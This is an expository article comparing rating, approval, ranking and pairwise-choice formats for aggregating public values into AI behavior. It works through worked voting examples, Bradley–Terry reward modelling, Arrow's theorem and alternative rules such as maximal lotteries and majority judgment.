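# Rating scales versus forced choice for aggregating public values into AI behavior

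## The four formats and how answers reach a model

People disagree about how an AI system should behave, including whether a chatbot should share political opinions, how much risk it should let a user take, and when it should refuse a request. Some developers and researchers respond by asking many people what they want, combining the answers, and using the result to write the system's rules or to train it. The respondents may be citizens in a public consultation or paid annotators who compare a chatbot's replies.

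A respondent can answer in one of four formats. An approval vote is a yes or no on each option. A rating is a score for each option on a fixed scale. A ranking orders three or more options from best to worst, and a pairwise choice names the better of two. The format matters because the same people with the same opinions can produce different results under different formats. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, have studied this problem since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections.

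### From a question to a model's behavior

Somebody first picks the options, which may be alternative replies to one prompt or general principles such as "the assistant should not take political sides". Respondents give their answers, and an aggregation rule combines them into one result. That result reaches the model either as training data for a second model that scores replies or as written principles.

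The scoring route is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Respondents see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, though in some versions they rank or score a whole group of replies. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network that takes in a reply and returns a number, so that the replies people preferred get higher numbers. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), reports that pairwise choice is the usual format and that developers who collect rankings often break them into pairs. To fit the reward model, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, in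 which the chance that a respondent picks one reply over another depends on the difference between the two replies' scores.

The final stage can amplify small differences. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues analyze, the trained model gives reply y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(y))

where π_base is the model before this training, r(y) is the reply's reward, and β sets how hard the training pushes. Take two replies that were equally likely beforehand and whose rewards differ by 0.05. With β at 1 the better-scoring reply becomes about 1.05 times as likely as the other. With β at 100 it becomes about 148 times as likely. A near-tie among respondents can therefore end up as a model that almost always does one thing.

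Respondents also judge only a small fraction of the replies a model will write, so the reward model has to extend their answers to replies, prompts and people outside the sample. According to the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation*, annotation projects may oversample long or controversial replies when choosing pairs to compare, which changes the aggregation rule that training in effect applies.

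Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses written principles to train a model. People first draw up a list of principles, called the constitution. The model drafts a reply and revises it several times, each time to fit a principle it is given from the list. The revised replies become training examples. A separate language model is then given some of the principles and two replies, and picks the reply that fits better. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. The method therefore still uses pairwise choices, but a language model makes them instead of people.

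Developers now rely a good deal on such documents. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, reports that in January 2026 Anthropic announced it would train its model Claude on an 84-page constitution meant to instill good judgment, instead of on a list of hard rules. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that OpenAI updated the Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, in the week before November 1, 2026. Someone has to decide what goes into these documents. The researchers who introduced Constitutional AI wrote their first list of principles ad hoc, for research purposes, and some AI companies have since consulted the public. Halpern and colleagues regard a constitution as a product of aggregation because it combines competing principles, and they add that someone must still use discretion when those principles conflict.

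Developers usually train reward models without deliberately choosing an aggregation rule. They pool answers from many respondents and fit the model as if disagreement were noise around one correct view. Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing the rule explicitly. In one of their proposals, a jury of respondents ranks the same set of replies, a chosen voting rule merges the rankings, and only the merged ranking goes into the reward model. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a reply, and developers then combine the predicted ratings for a representative sample of people.

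Public input could also enter much earlier. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find that it could inform decisions throughout the development process: whether to build a system for a given use, which data to collect, how to label the data, what architecture to choose, and what objective to train for. They observe that a small number of decision-makers currently make most of these decisions centrally.

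### What each format records

One question can illustrate all four formats. A user asks an assistant for its political opinion. The assistant may decline (A), give its own view (B) or set out both sides (C). One respondent is fairly content with A and C but dislikes B, so on a scale from 0 to 10 she would rate A at 7, B at 3 and C at 6.

| Format | Her answer | Number of different answers the format allows |
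|---|---|---|
| Rating, 0 to 10 | A 7, C 6, B 3 | 1,331 |
| Approval vote | yes to A and C, no to B | 8 |
| Ranking without ties | A, then C, then B | 6 |
| Pairwise choice between A and B | A | 2 |

Her ratings contain the most information. They determine her ranking and all her pairwise choices, and also her approvals if she says where her cut-off lies, but none of these is enough to recover her ratings. Ratings of 10, 9 and 0 give the same ranking as 7, 6 and 3, and so do ratings of 3, 2 and 1 from someone who thinks all three options are poor. A ranking therefore omits both how far apart the options are and how good she thinks they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats a ranking as a restricted kind of grading, with exactly as many grades as options and no two options on the same grade. With ratings, the number of grades need not match the number of options,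 and two options can share a grade.

This is the difference between ordinal information, which is the option she prefers, and cardinal information, which also includes how much she prefers it. Numerical ratings are meant to capture cardinal information, but a rating can be useful without it. Grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible" have an order and a level but no measured distance between them. Ratings also lose some information, because two options that she can only just tell apart get the same score on a coarse scale.

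It isn't always clear what a rating measures, either. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, whose book on voting by grades was taught in *PHIL 308S* (Pacuit, 2012), hold that a grade differs from a preference, since a judge may dislike a wine and still grade it highly for its merits. A respondent who gives a reply 8 out of 10 might mean that she enjoyed it, or that a public assistant ought to talk that way. The question's wording has to make clear which is meant, in the other formats as well.

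In an approval vote, she marks each reply as acceptable or not. She approves A and C but not B. Her ranking doesn't show which replies she finds acceptable, and her approvals don't show that she prefers A to C, so neither can be derived from the other. Agreeing or disagreeing with each statement in a list is the same format, with statements in place of replies.

A pairwise choice gives the least information of the four formats, and a single one gives none about the third option. Covering every pair among n options takes n(n − 1)/2 choices, which is 3 for three options but 190 for twenty, so a respondent facing a long list will usually see only some of the pairs. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person makes just one choice, an indifferent population and one split evenly between two passionate camps both produce a fifty-fifty result.

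Rankings and pairwise choices can allow ties. When they don't allow "equal" or "neither" as an answer, the format is a forced choice. Someone who finds A and C equally good must then put one of them first, and nobody can later distinguish that pick from a real preference.

Conitzer and colleagues want a format to be natural for people, informative about their values, and usable by developers in training. Open comments in a text box do well on the first two criteria but were hard to use with the methods of 2024. Asking people to sort replies alphabetically would be natural and easy to use but would reveal nothing about their values. All four formats here are usable, and their supporters mostly disagree about how natural and informative each one is.

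### One hundred respondents, three winners

Suppose 100 people answer the question about political opinions. Fifty-one share the views of the respondent above, and the other 49 strongly want the assistant to state its opinions.

| Respondents | A: decline | B: own view | C: both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 49 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Assume that everyone answers sincerely, although some of them could do better by misstating their ratings.

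In pairwise choices, A beats B by 51 to 49 and beats C by the same margin. This makes A the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two. The Borda count instead scores each option by how often respondents rank it above the others. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. A gets 51 × 2 = 102 points, C gets 100 because all 100 respondents rank it second, and B gets 49 × 2 = 98. The two methods can pick different winners, but here both pick A.

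With ratings and a simple average, the order changes completely. B comes first with a mean of (51 × 3 + 49 × 10) / 100 = 6.43, C comes second with 6.00, and A, the previous winner, comes last with 3.57.

Now take an approval vote, and suppose that people approve whatever they would rate 6 or more. Everybody approves C.

| Method | A: decline | B: own view | C: both sides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
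| Pairwise majorities won | 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Borda count | 102 | 98 | 100 | A |
| Mean rating | 3.57 | 6.43 | 6.00 | B |
| Approvals | 51 | 49 | 100 | C |

People's views are the same in every row, but the assistant would decline to answer, share its own opinion, or set out both sides depending on how its developers put the question and counted the answers. There is a reasonable case for each outcome. A slim majority prefers A, but the other 49 people rate it at zero. B produces the largest total satisfaction, provided that one person's 10 really does outweigh another person's 7. Nobody objects to C, though it is also nobody's favorite.

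The approval result is the most fragile of these because it depends on the cut-off. If people approve only options they would rate 7 or more, C loses all its approvals and A wins with 51.

### The format and the aggregation rule

The results in that table depend partly on the format and partly on how the answers are combined. In Pacuit's presentation, Balinski and Laraki define a voting mechanism by the form of its inputs and the procedure that combines them. The mean is one procedure for combining ratings, and the median, the middle value once the ratings are in order, is another. In the example, the median is 7 for A, 6 for C and 3 for B, so A wins and B drops from first place to last on the same ratings. The median takes no account of how far the other ratings lie from the middle, so changing B's 49 tens to fours would leave its median at 3.

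In a smaller example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on voting methods, three rules produce three different winners. Five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4. One candidate has the highest mean grade, another has the highest median, and the third beats each of them in a majority vote based on the same grades.

Rankings are no different. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here X, Y and Z.

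| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

The Borda count elects Z, with 25 points against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. Here it eliminates Z, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the pairwise majorities and drops the narrowest one when they form a cycle, which elects Y.

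So "ratings favor B" is incomplete without the aggregation rule. The format still matters because it limits which rules can be used. Ratings allow the mean and the median, and with some way to handle ties, they can be converted to rankings and used with any ranking rule. Rankings allow the Borda count, instant runoff and pairwise majorities, but not a mean. A pool of separate pairwise choices is enough for majorities and the Borda count, but not for instant runoff, which needs each person's whole ranking. Approval votes allow little besides counting.

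The distinction also applies to model training. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of replies before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues show that this step changes the rule that training approximates, from something close to the Borda count to a count of the majority contests each reply wins. Respondents answer in the same format either way and may never learn that the rule has changed. *Aggregation* describes the choice of rule as a value judgment, which seems right, and developers can make that judgment without noticing.

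### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a good enough rule for rankings would end the argument. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, in one precise sense, there is no such rule. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings that people might submit.
- It always produces a collective ordering from better to worse, possibly with ties and never with a cycle.
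- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ordering does too.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people order those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the collective ordering always follows.

Pairwise majority voting can fail to produce an ordering. Suppose three respondents rank the assistant's options, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the developers pick, a majority prefers another.

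The Borda count always gives an ordering, but it fails independence. In the example with 100 respondents, if five of the 51 who rank A first move B above C, B wins with 103 points to A's 102 and C's 95. The collective order of A and B has flipped even though nobody changed their view of A against B. Conitzer and colleagues conclude more generally that methods for combining rankings must give up some independence to avoid dictators and small groups with a veto.

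The other way out depends on people's rankings having some structure. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur if the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favorite, at least with an odd number of voters; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the result. The 51–49 example has this structure, because when the options are ordered as decline, both sides, own view, each camp's liking falls steadily from one end to the other. The example has no cycle, and A is a clear Condorcet winner. The three formats still elect three different options, so Arrow's theorem cannot explain the difference there. The results differ because rankings leave out information about levels and gaps.

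Arrow left that information out on purpose. His theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input, because he saw no sense in adding one person's satisfaction to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the impossibility no longer holds once people submit grades. With an odd number of people, ordering the options by their median grade satisfies all of the theorem's conditions, suitably restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged this possibility late in his life, saying in a 2012 interview that letting voters call an option good or bad "changes the nature of voting".

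Balinski and Laraki insist that this escape requires the people grading to share a common language of grades, and the philosopher Michael Morreau has shown why. If people may have very different thresholds for calling something "good", a set of grades holds no more information than the rankings behind it, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies. Replacing grades with exact measurements of satisfaction doesn't solve this by itself. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that an impossibility remains even when everyone's strength of preference is known precisely, unless one person's strength of preference can also be compared with another's. Arrow's theorem therefore counts in favor of ratings only to the extent that a 7 from one respondent means roughly the same as a 7 from another.

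## The case for comparisons

A pairwise choice avoids the question of whether one person's 7 means the same as another's. Someone can say reply A is better than reply B without deciding how good either one is. A generous grader and a harsh one give the same answer if they agree on the order. Supporters add that people find comparing easier than scoring, and that statisticians have a well-understood way to turn comparisons into scores.

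### How much easier comparing is

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether asking for comparisons can work better than asking for ratings, even though a person's ratings determine her ranking. It reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 workers, who had an equal chance of being asked to give every item a number or to say which of two items had the higher number. To judge both groups by the same measure, the researchers converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had scored higher.

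| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
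| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing produced less error in all seven tasks and took between 27% and 73% less time, although part of the saving may come from giving fewer answers, since one choice covers two items. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each and then checking which score is higher. If so, a person's ratings may not show which item she would have chosen if asked to compare them directly.

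The gains were largest on questions of fact. Many people know which of two cities is further away without knowing the mileage. On the two tasks that asked for opinions, which are closer to questions about how an AI should behave, the gains were only 2 and 5 percentage points. Less disagreement on those tasks is not necessarily better, because people may really have different opinions.

Converting scores into comparisons also discards the extra information that scores are supposed to provide, so Shah and colleagues kept the raw scores in a second analysis. For three of the tasks, they estimated the true values from the answers of five randomly chosen workers in each group, repeating this 100 times. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for city distances, from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, scores had slightly lower error, at 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons recovered the order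 of the items better in all three tasks.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains mathematically why neither format always wins. With enough answers, the error under both formats shrinks at the same rate, in proportion to the number of items divided by the number of answers. The better format therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. The threshold for choosing between them depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the true values, not on the number of items or answers. Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise by collecting a few answers in both formats to questions whose answers are known. That is hard to do for questions about values, where nobody has an answer key. Developers could ask the same person twice and see whether her answer changes, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate.

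### From Thurstone to reward models

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of comparative judgment in 1927. In the version that Shah and colleagues use, each item has a true quality, people perceive the difference between two items with some random error, and they pick whichever seems better at that moment. Answers will be mixed when two items are close in quality and nearly unanimous when they are far apart. So although a single answer doesn't show how far apart two items are, many comparisons together can.

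Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a simpler formula in 1952. Each option a has a score r(a), and

P(a is chosen over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The chances depend only on the gap, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them, and respondents don't have to agree on what counts as zero.

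To fit the model, one looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. This is the same as minimizing

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

with one term for each answer. A term is close to zero when the winner already scores much higher than the loser, and large when the scores have them the wrong way round. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied this problem for tournaments and, as *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) recounts, showed that the fit has a single best solution. This requires enough comparisons to connect all the items. The guarantee applies to a list of items with one score each. When r is a neural network that reads a prompt and a reply, the same formula serves as the training objective but the guarantee is lost.

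*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the Bradley–Terry model into modern AI training. The researchers wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs behavior that people can recognize but can't easily define, such as a good backflip. People watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers used the model to train a neural network on these answers, and the network's output served as the agent's reward. Contractors took three to five seconds per question. In the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 answers performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The backflip took 900 answers, collected in under an hour.

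Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. They report this as experience and give no measurements. They also ran an experiment comparing the two kinds of data, but a program supplied the answers from the true reward, so it didn't test how consistent people are. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better. The robotics result is therefore evidence that comparisons can be easier for a machine to learn from.

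Developers have mostly stayed with this approach. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to one chosen and one rejected reply, and keeps any ratings separately. Some annotators do say how much better a reply is. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other, with no neutral point. Reducing such an answer to "chosen" and "rejected" discards the strength of the preference.

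### What the fit does with a divided population

In the example with 51 and 49 respondents, 51% prefer A (decline to answer) to C (set out both sides), 51% prefer C to B (state an opinion), and 51% prefer A to B. If respondents see each pair equally often, the fitted scores, centered on zero, are as follows.

| | A: decline | C: both sides | B: own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score | +0.027 | 0 | −0.027 |
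| Mean rating | 3.57 | 6.00 | 6.43 |

The order by fitted score is the reverse of the order by mean rating. Neighboring options are only about 0.027 apart in fitted score, although A and B differ by almost 3 points in mean rating. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 51–49 split comes from people who can barely tell two options apart and choose almost at random, but here it comes from two groups with firm, opposing views.

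Small gaps can still produce a model that gives one reply most of the time. If the three replies were equally likely before training and developers set β to 100 in the formula from the previous section, the trained model declines about 93% of the time, sets out both sides about 6% of the time, and almost never gives an opinion.

The order A, C, B is also the order of the Borda count, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this is no coincidence. Their result assumes unlimited data, equally sampled pairs, and scores that can take any value. Let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b. At the best fit, a small change in r(a) no longer improves the objective, and working this out gives, for every option a,

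Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

where both sums run over all the other options b. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets, averaged over respondents. Option A gets 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02, which is its 102 Borda points divided by 100 people. Since raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, the option with more actual wins must end up with the higher score.

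A single reward model trained on comparisons from people with different preferences implicitly aggregates those preferences by Borda count. One advantage is that nobody gains influence by feeling more strongly, because each person's contribution to an option depends on how many other options she ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a rule that follows the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

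They also identify a condition under which comparisons and average satisfaction rank options in the same order. Each person's liking for an option differs by some amount from the average for that option. If these differences follow the same distribution for every option and are independent between options, the fitted scores rank the options by their true averages, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary noise in people's judgments may come close to meeting this condition. The 51–49 example doesn't meet it, because everyone likes C equally while A divides people sharply.

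Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. Comparisons count the majority's mild irritation the same as the minority's need, so the chatbot is trained to leave the information out. They prove that, even with unlimited data, no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone when it doesn't know who gave which answer.

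They nonetheless keep comparisons and change what the model learns from them, estimating a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single one. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version, the replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture, so the method had detected the conflict. Another version scored replies by the low end of their range. It scored a harmful reply above a safe one on 13% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with the ordinary model's 68%.

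### When some pairs appear more often

The Borda result assumes that every pair appears equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which restates the proof, warns that the result may fail otherwise. With uneven sampling, each pair counts in proportion to how often respondents saw it, so an option's score also depends on which other options it was paired with.

In the 51–49 example, sampling some pairs more often than others can change the gaps between fitted scores but not their order, because all three majorities agree with the order A, C, B. The order can change in the variant where five of the 51 people move B above C, which made B the Borda winner by 103 points to 102. With equal sampling, B's fitted score is 0.013 higher than A's. If respondents keep the same preferences but see A against B twice as often as they see each of the other pairs, A's score is 0.008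 higher than B's.

If the Bradley–Terry model is true, uneven sampling doesn't prevent its estimates from converging on the right scores. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove this for a wide range of designs in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. Some designs need far more data than others, though, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that estimates can become unstable when few comparisons connect the items. But a population with two opposed groups generally doesn't fit the model, and then more data won't remove the effect of the sampling.

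This conflicts with efforts to save annotators' time. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons among 100 items and developed a method that repeatedly chooses the pairs whose outcomes are most uncertain. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit did better only after more than 17,500. This partly answers the complaint that a comparison yields little information. But every item in the simulation had one true value. Where people's values differ, the method for choosing pairs becomes part of the voting rule, and an efficient choice of pairs may favor one group.

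### Keeping comparisons and changing the rule

Many social choice theorists accept these problems but blame the Borda count, or the Bradley–Terry fit, rather than the comparisons. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue is the majority's first choice, yet red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. If green were not on the list, blue would win. A reward model trained on these comparisons would therefore favor red only because the list included an option that nobody ranks first.

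A Condorcet method would elect blue, because it always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and pairwise choices are enough to find it. Condorcet methods differ in what they do when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry fit with equal sampling puts C first, because C has the most wins overall. Strong training on that fit produces a model that almost always does C, although 55% of people prefer B to C.

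Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a rule called maximal lotteries, which gives each option a probability instead of naming one winner. The probabilities ensure that, for any rival, a randomly chosen person is at least as likely to prefer the option drawn from the lottery as to prefer the rival. In the cycle above, the probabilities are 20% for A, 40% for B and 40% for C. Against always choosing C, for example, the lottery wins 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 50% of the time, counting a draw of C as half a win. When a Condorcet winner exists, it gets a probability of 100%.

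Language models already choose their words partly at random, so a lottery suits them better than it would suit writing a single public rule. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates a maximal lottery. Instead of giving each reply a single score, the method trains the model to do at least as well as any alternative in head-to-head comparisons. In their controlled experiments, it followed majority preferences and handled cycles better than standard training.

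*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in maximal lotteries, which is that small changes in who votes can shift the probabilities sharply. The paper studied LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots, and grouped votes by the language of the prompt. The standard lottery put all its weight on one chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse with some language groups. A robust version, which maximizes the win rate in the worst-off group, spread the weight over four chatbots. This raised the lowest group's win rate and modestly lowered the win rates in the groups that had done best. The robust version requires knowing which group each answer came from, and developers discard that information when they pool answers anonymously.

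In the running example, A beats both other options, so every Condorcet method, including maximal lotteries, elects A even though 49 people rate it at zero. Supporters of these methods can reply that the comparisons contain no reliable evidence about those zeros, and that everyone at least knows how to count a majority. Social choice theorists have measured how much average benefit a rule can lose in this way, which they call distortion.

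### When everyone agrees and the fit does not

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one option above another even when every respondent prefers the second. This failure is harder to defend than a disputed choice between majorities and averages, and the plain Borda count never produces it. The failure can arise when a reward model scores replies by their features, which it must do to judge replies that nobody has compared.

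A simple version of their construction uses two features, such as detail and courtesy. Reply a has 2 units of detail and 1 of courtesy, reply b has 1 of each, and reply c has neither. Sixty percent of people like detail and like courtesy three times as much, so they rank a first, then b, then c. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about courtesy, so they rank the replies in the opposite order. Each reply has a near-copy with 0.01 less detail, and the copy of c also has 0.005 more courtesy. Everyone prefers that copy to c. The majority prefers it because the extra courtesy outweighs the lost detail, and the minority prefers it because it has less detail.

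The reward model must give each feature one weight. People split 60–40 on every pair of the three main replies, so the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. The replies' detail values of 2, 1 and 0 are already evenly spaced, so the fit puts a weight of roughly 0.27 on detail and almost none on courtesy. The copy of c has less detail than c, so it scores lower, even though every respondent prefers it. Ranking this pair correctly would barely improve the fit because the two replies are so similar, and the weights needed to do it would worsen the fit on the other pairs.

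Ge and colleagues show that the problem also affects a broad class of fitting objectives similar to the Bradley–Terry formula. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting guarantees that the model follows the majorities whenever its features allow, but it can still violate a unanimous preference. Any rule for such models that uses only the winner of each pair has the same flaw, because it counts a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

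Their repair starts from the Copeland rule, which scores each option by how many majority contests it wins. The procedure first discards every ordering that contradicts a unanimous preference or that no set of feature weights could produce. From the remaining orderings, it puts the option with the highest Copeland score first, then the highest-scoring option still possible second, and so on. A computer can do this efficiently, and respondents still only have to compare options. Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and did not set out to show that the repair trains better models. Real reward models have thousands of features rather than two, which leaves more room to fit every pair, and the proof doesn't establish how often actual training overrides a unanimous view.

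The Habermas Machine is a working system that keeps people's rankings separate until a voting rule combines them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines these rankings with the Schulze method, a Condorcet method that settles cycles by comparing the strongest chains of majority wins. Members then criticize the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revision. Because the system uses predicted rankings as votes, a member whose views the model predicts badly has less real influence than the others.

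### How much one comparison per person can reveal

Comparisons may also reveal more about average satisfaction than the Pell Grant example suggests. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person's satisfaction with a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features, with weights that differ from person to person. It proves that one comparison per person, from enough people, is sufficient to find the reply with the highest average satisfaction. Someone who cares mostly about courtesy will favor the more courteous reply in most pairs, so averaging many people's answers to well-chosen questions reveals the population's average weights. One comparison per person can't show how unequally a reply would satisfy people, but two can, because they are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

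The earlier impossibility proof doesn't apply because this model adds two assumptions. The first is that developers can produce pairs of replies that differ in any combination of features they want to ask about. The second is that every person's weights have the same overall size, so nobody cares more than anyone else about the whole set of questions. The low-income student's need for the grant information can then count for more than another student's irritation, but only if the low-income student cares correspondingly less about other things.

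## The case for ratings

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether two common medicines are safe to take together. One reply is short, and the other adds a warning about a rare reaction. Of 100 respondents, 80 find the warning slightly tedious, but the other 20 have a condition that makes the reaction dangerous. In a second group of 100, 80 find the warning so alarming that the reply is useless to them, while 20 slightly prefer to have it.

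| Public | Respondents | Rating of short reply | Rating of reply with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 7 | 6 |
| First | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 20 | 6 | 7 |

In both publics, 80 people choose the short reply and 20 choose the one with the warning. A developer who collects only these choices has to treat the two publics alike, however many people take part. With mean ratings, the developer can distinguish them, because the reply with the warning wins by 6.8 to 5.6 in the first public and loses by 1.4 to 9.2 in the second.

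The political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether any rules could stop an apathetic majority from overriding a minority with a strong preference, but he didn't propose any, as Balinski and Laraki recount in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (2017). Such rules would need information about how strong people's preferences are. *Deepest Voting* (2021) notes that ratings carry this information and rankings don't. But supporters of ratings disagree about what a rating measures, and so about how to combine ratings.

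### Adding up benefit

In score voting, also called range voting, people give each option a number, and the option with the highest total or average wins. The usual justification is that each number is an estimate of how much good the option would do that person, so the total is an estimate of how much good it would do everyone. In the first public, 80 people lose one point each from the warning and 20 people gain ten points each, for a net gain of 120 points. Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, uses "utilitarian voting" for every rule that lets people score all the options on a set scale. These rules include approval voting, where the scores are 0 and 1, and a version with the scores −1, 0 and 1.

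Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, so it doesn't cover score voting. *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, a page by campaigners for score voting, argues that averages meet his conditions anyway. No single person can dictate the result. If everyone rates A above B, A has the higher average. Ratings of C don't enter the averages for A or B, so C can't affect their order.

That last step depends on how the independence condition is worded, as noted on the page. In Arrow's version, the result for two options may depend only on how each person ranks them, and averaging ratings violates this condition. In the 51–49 example, B has a mean of 6.43 and A has 3.57. If the 49 people who favor B lowered their rating of it from 10 to 4, they would still prefer it to A, which they rate at 0. But B's mean would fall to 3.49, below A's. This is arguably what a measure of intensity should do, since support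 for B has weakened.

Independence also requires people's ratings to stay the same when the list of options changes. But many people may stretch their ratings to fill the scale, giving 10 to their favorite option and 0 to their least favorite. In the 51–49 example, the 51 would then rate A at 10, C at 7.5 and B at 0, and the other 49 would answer as before. C would win with a mean of 6.77, ahead of A with 5.10 and B with 4.90. If last-placed B then dropped out and everyone stretched their ratings again, A would beat C by 5.10 to 4.90. Averages therefore avoid Arrow's problem only if people rate each option on its own, not relative to the others on offer.

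According to *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, Arrow said in 2012 that score voting with three or four levels was probably the best way to elect a single winner.

### Judging in words

Balinski and Laraki want people to give ratings but object to adding them up. In their system, majority judgment, voters answer a definite question, such as what kind of president each candidate would make, with one of about seven grades from "Outstanding" to "To Reject". The candidate with the highest median grade wins. A median of "Good" means that a majority thinks the candidate deserves at least "Good" and a majority thinks at most "Good". With an even number of voters, the lower of the two middle grades counts. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, insist that such a grade is a judgment of merit and "has strictly nothing to do with a utility".

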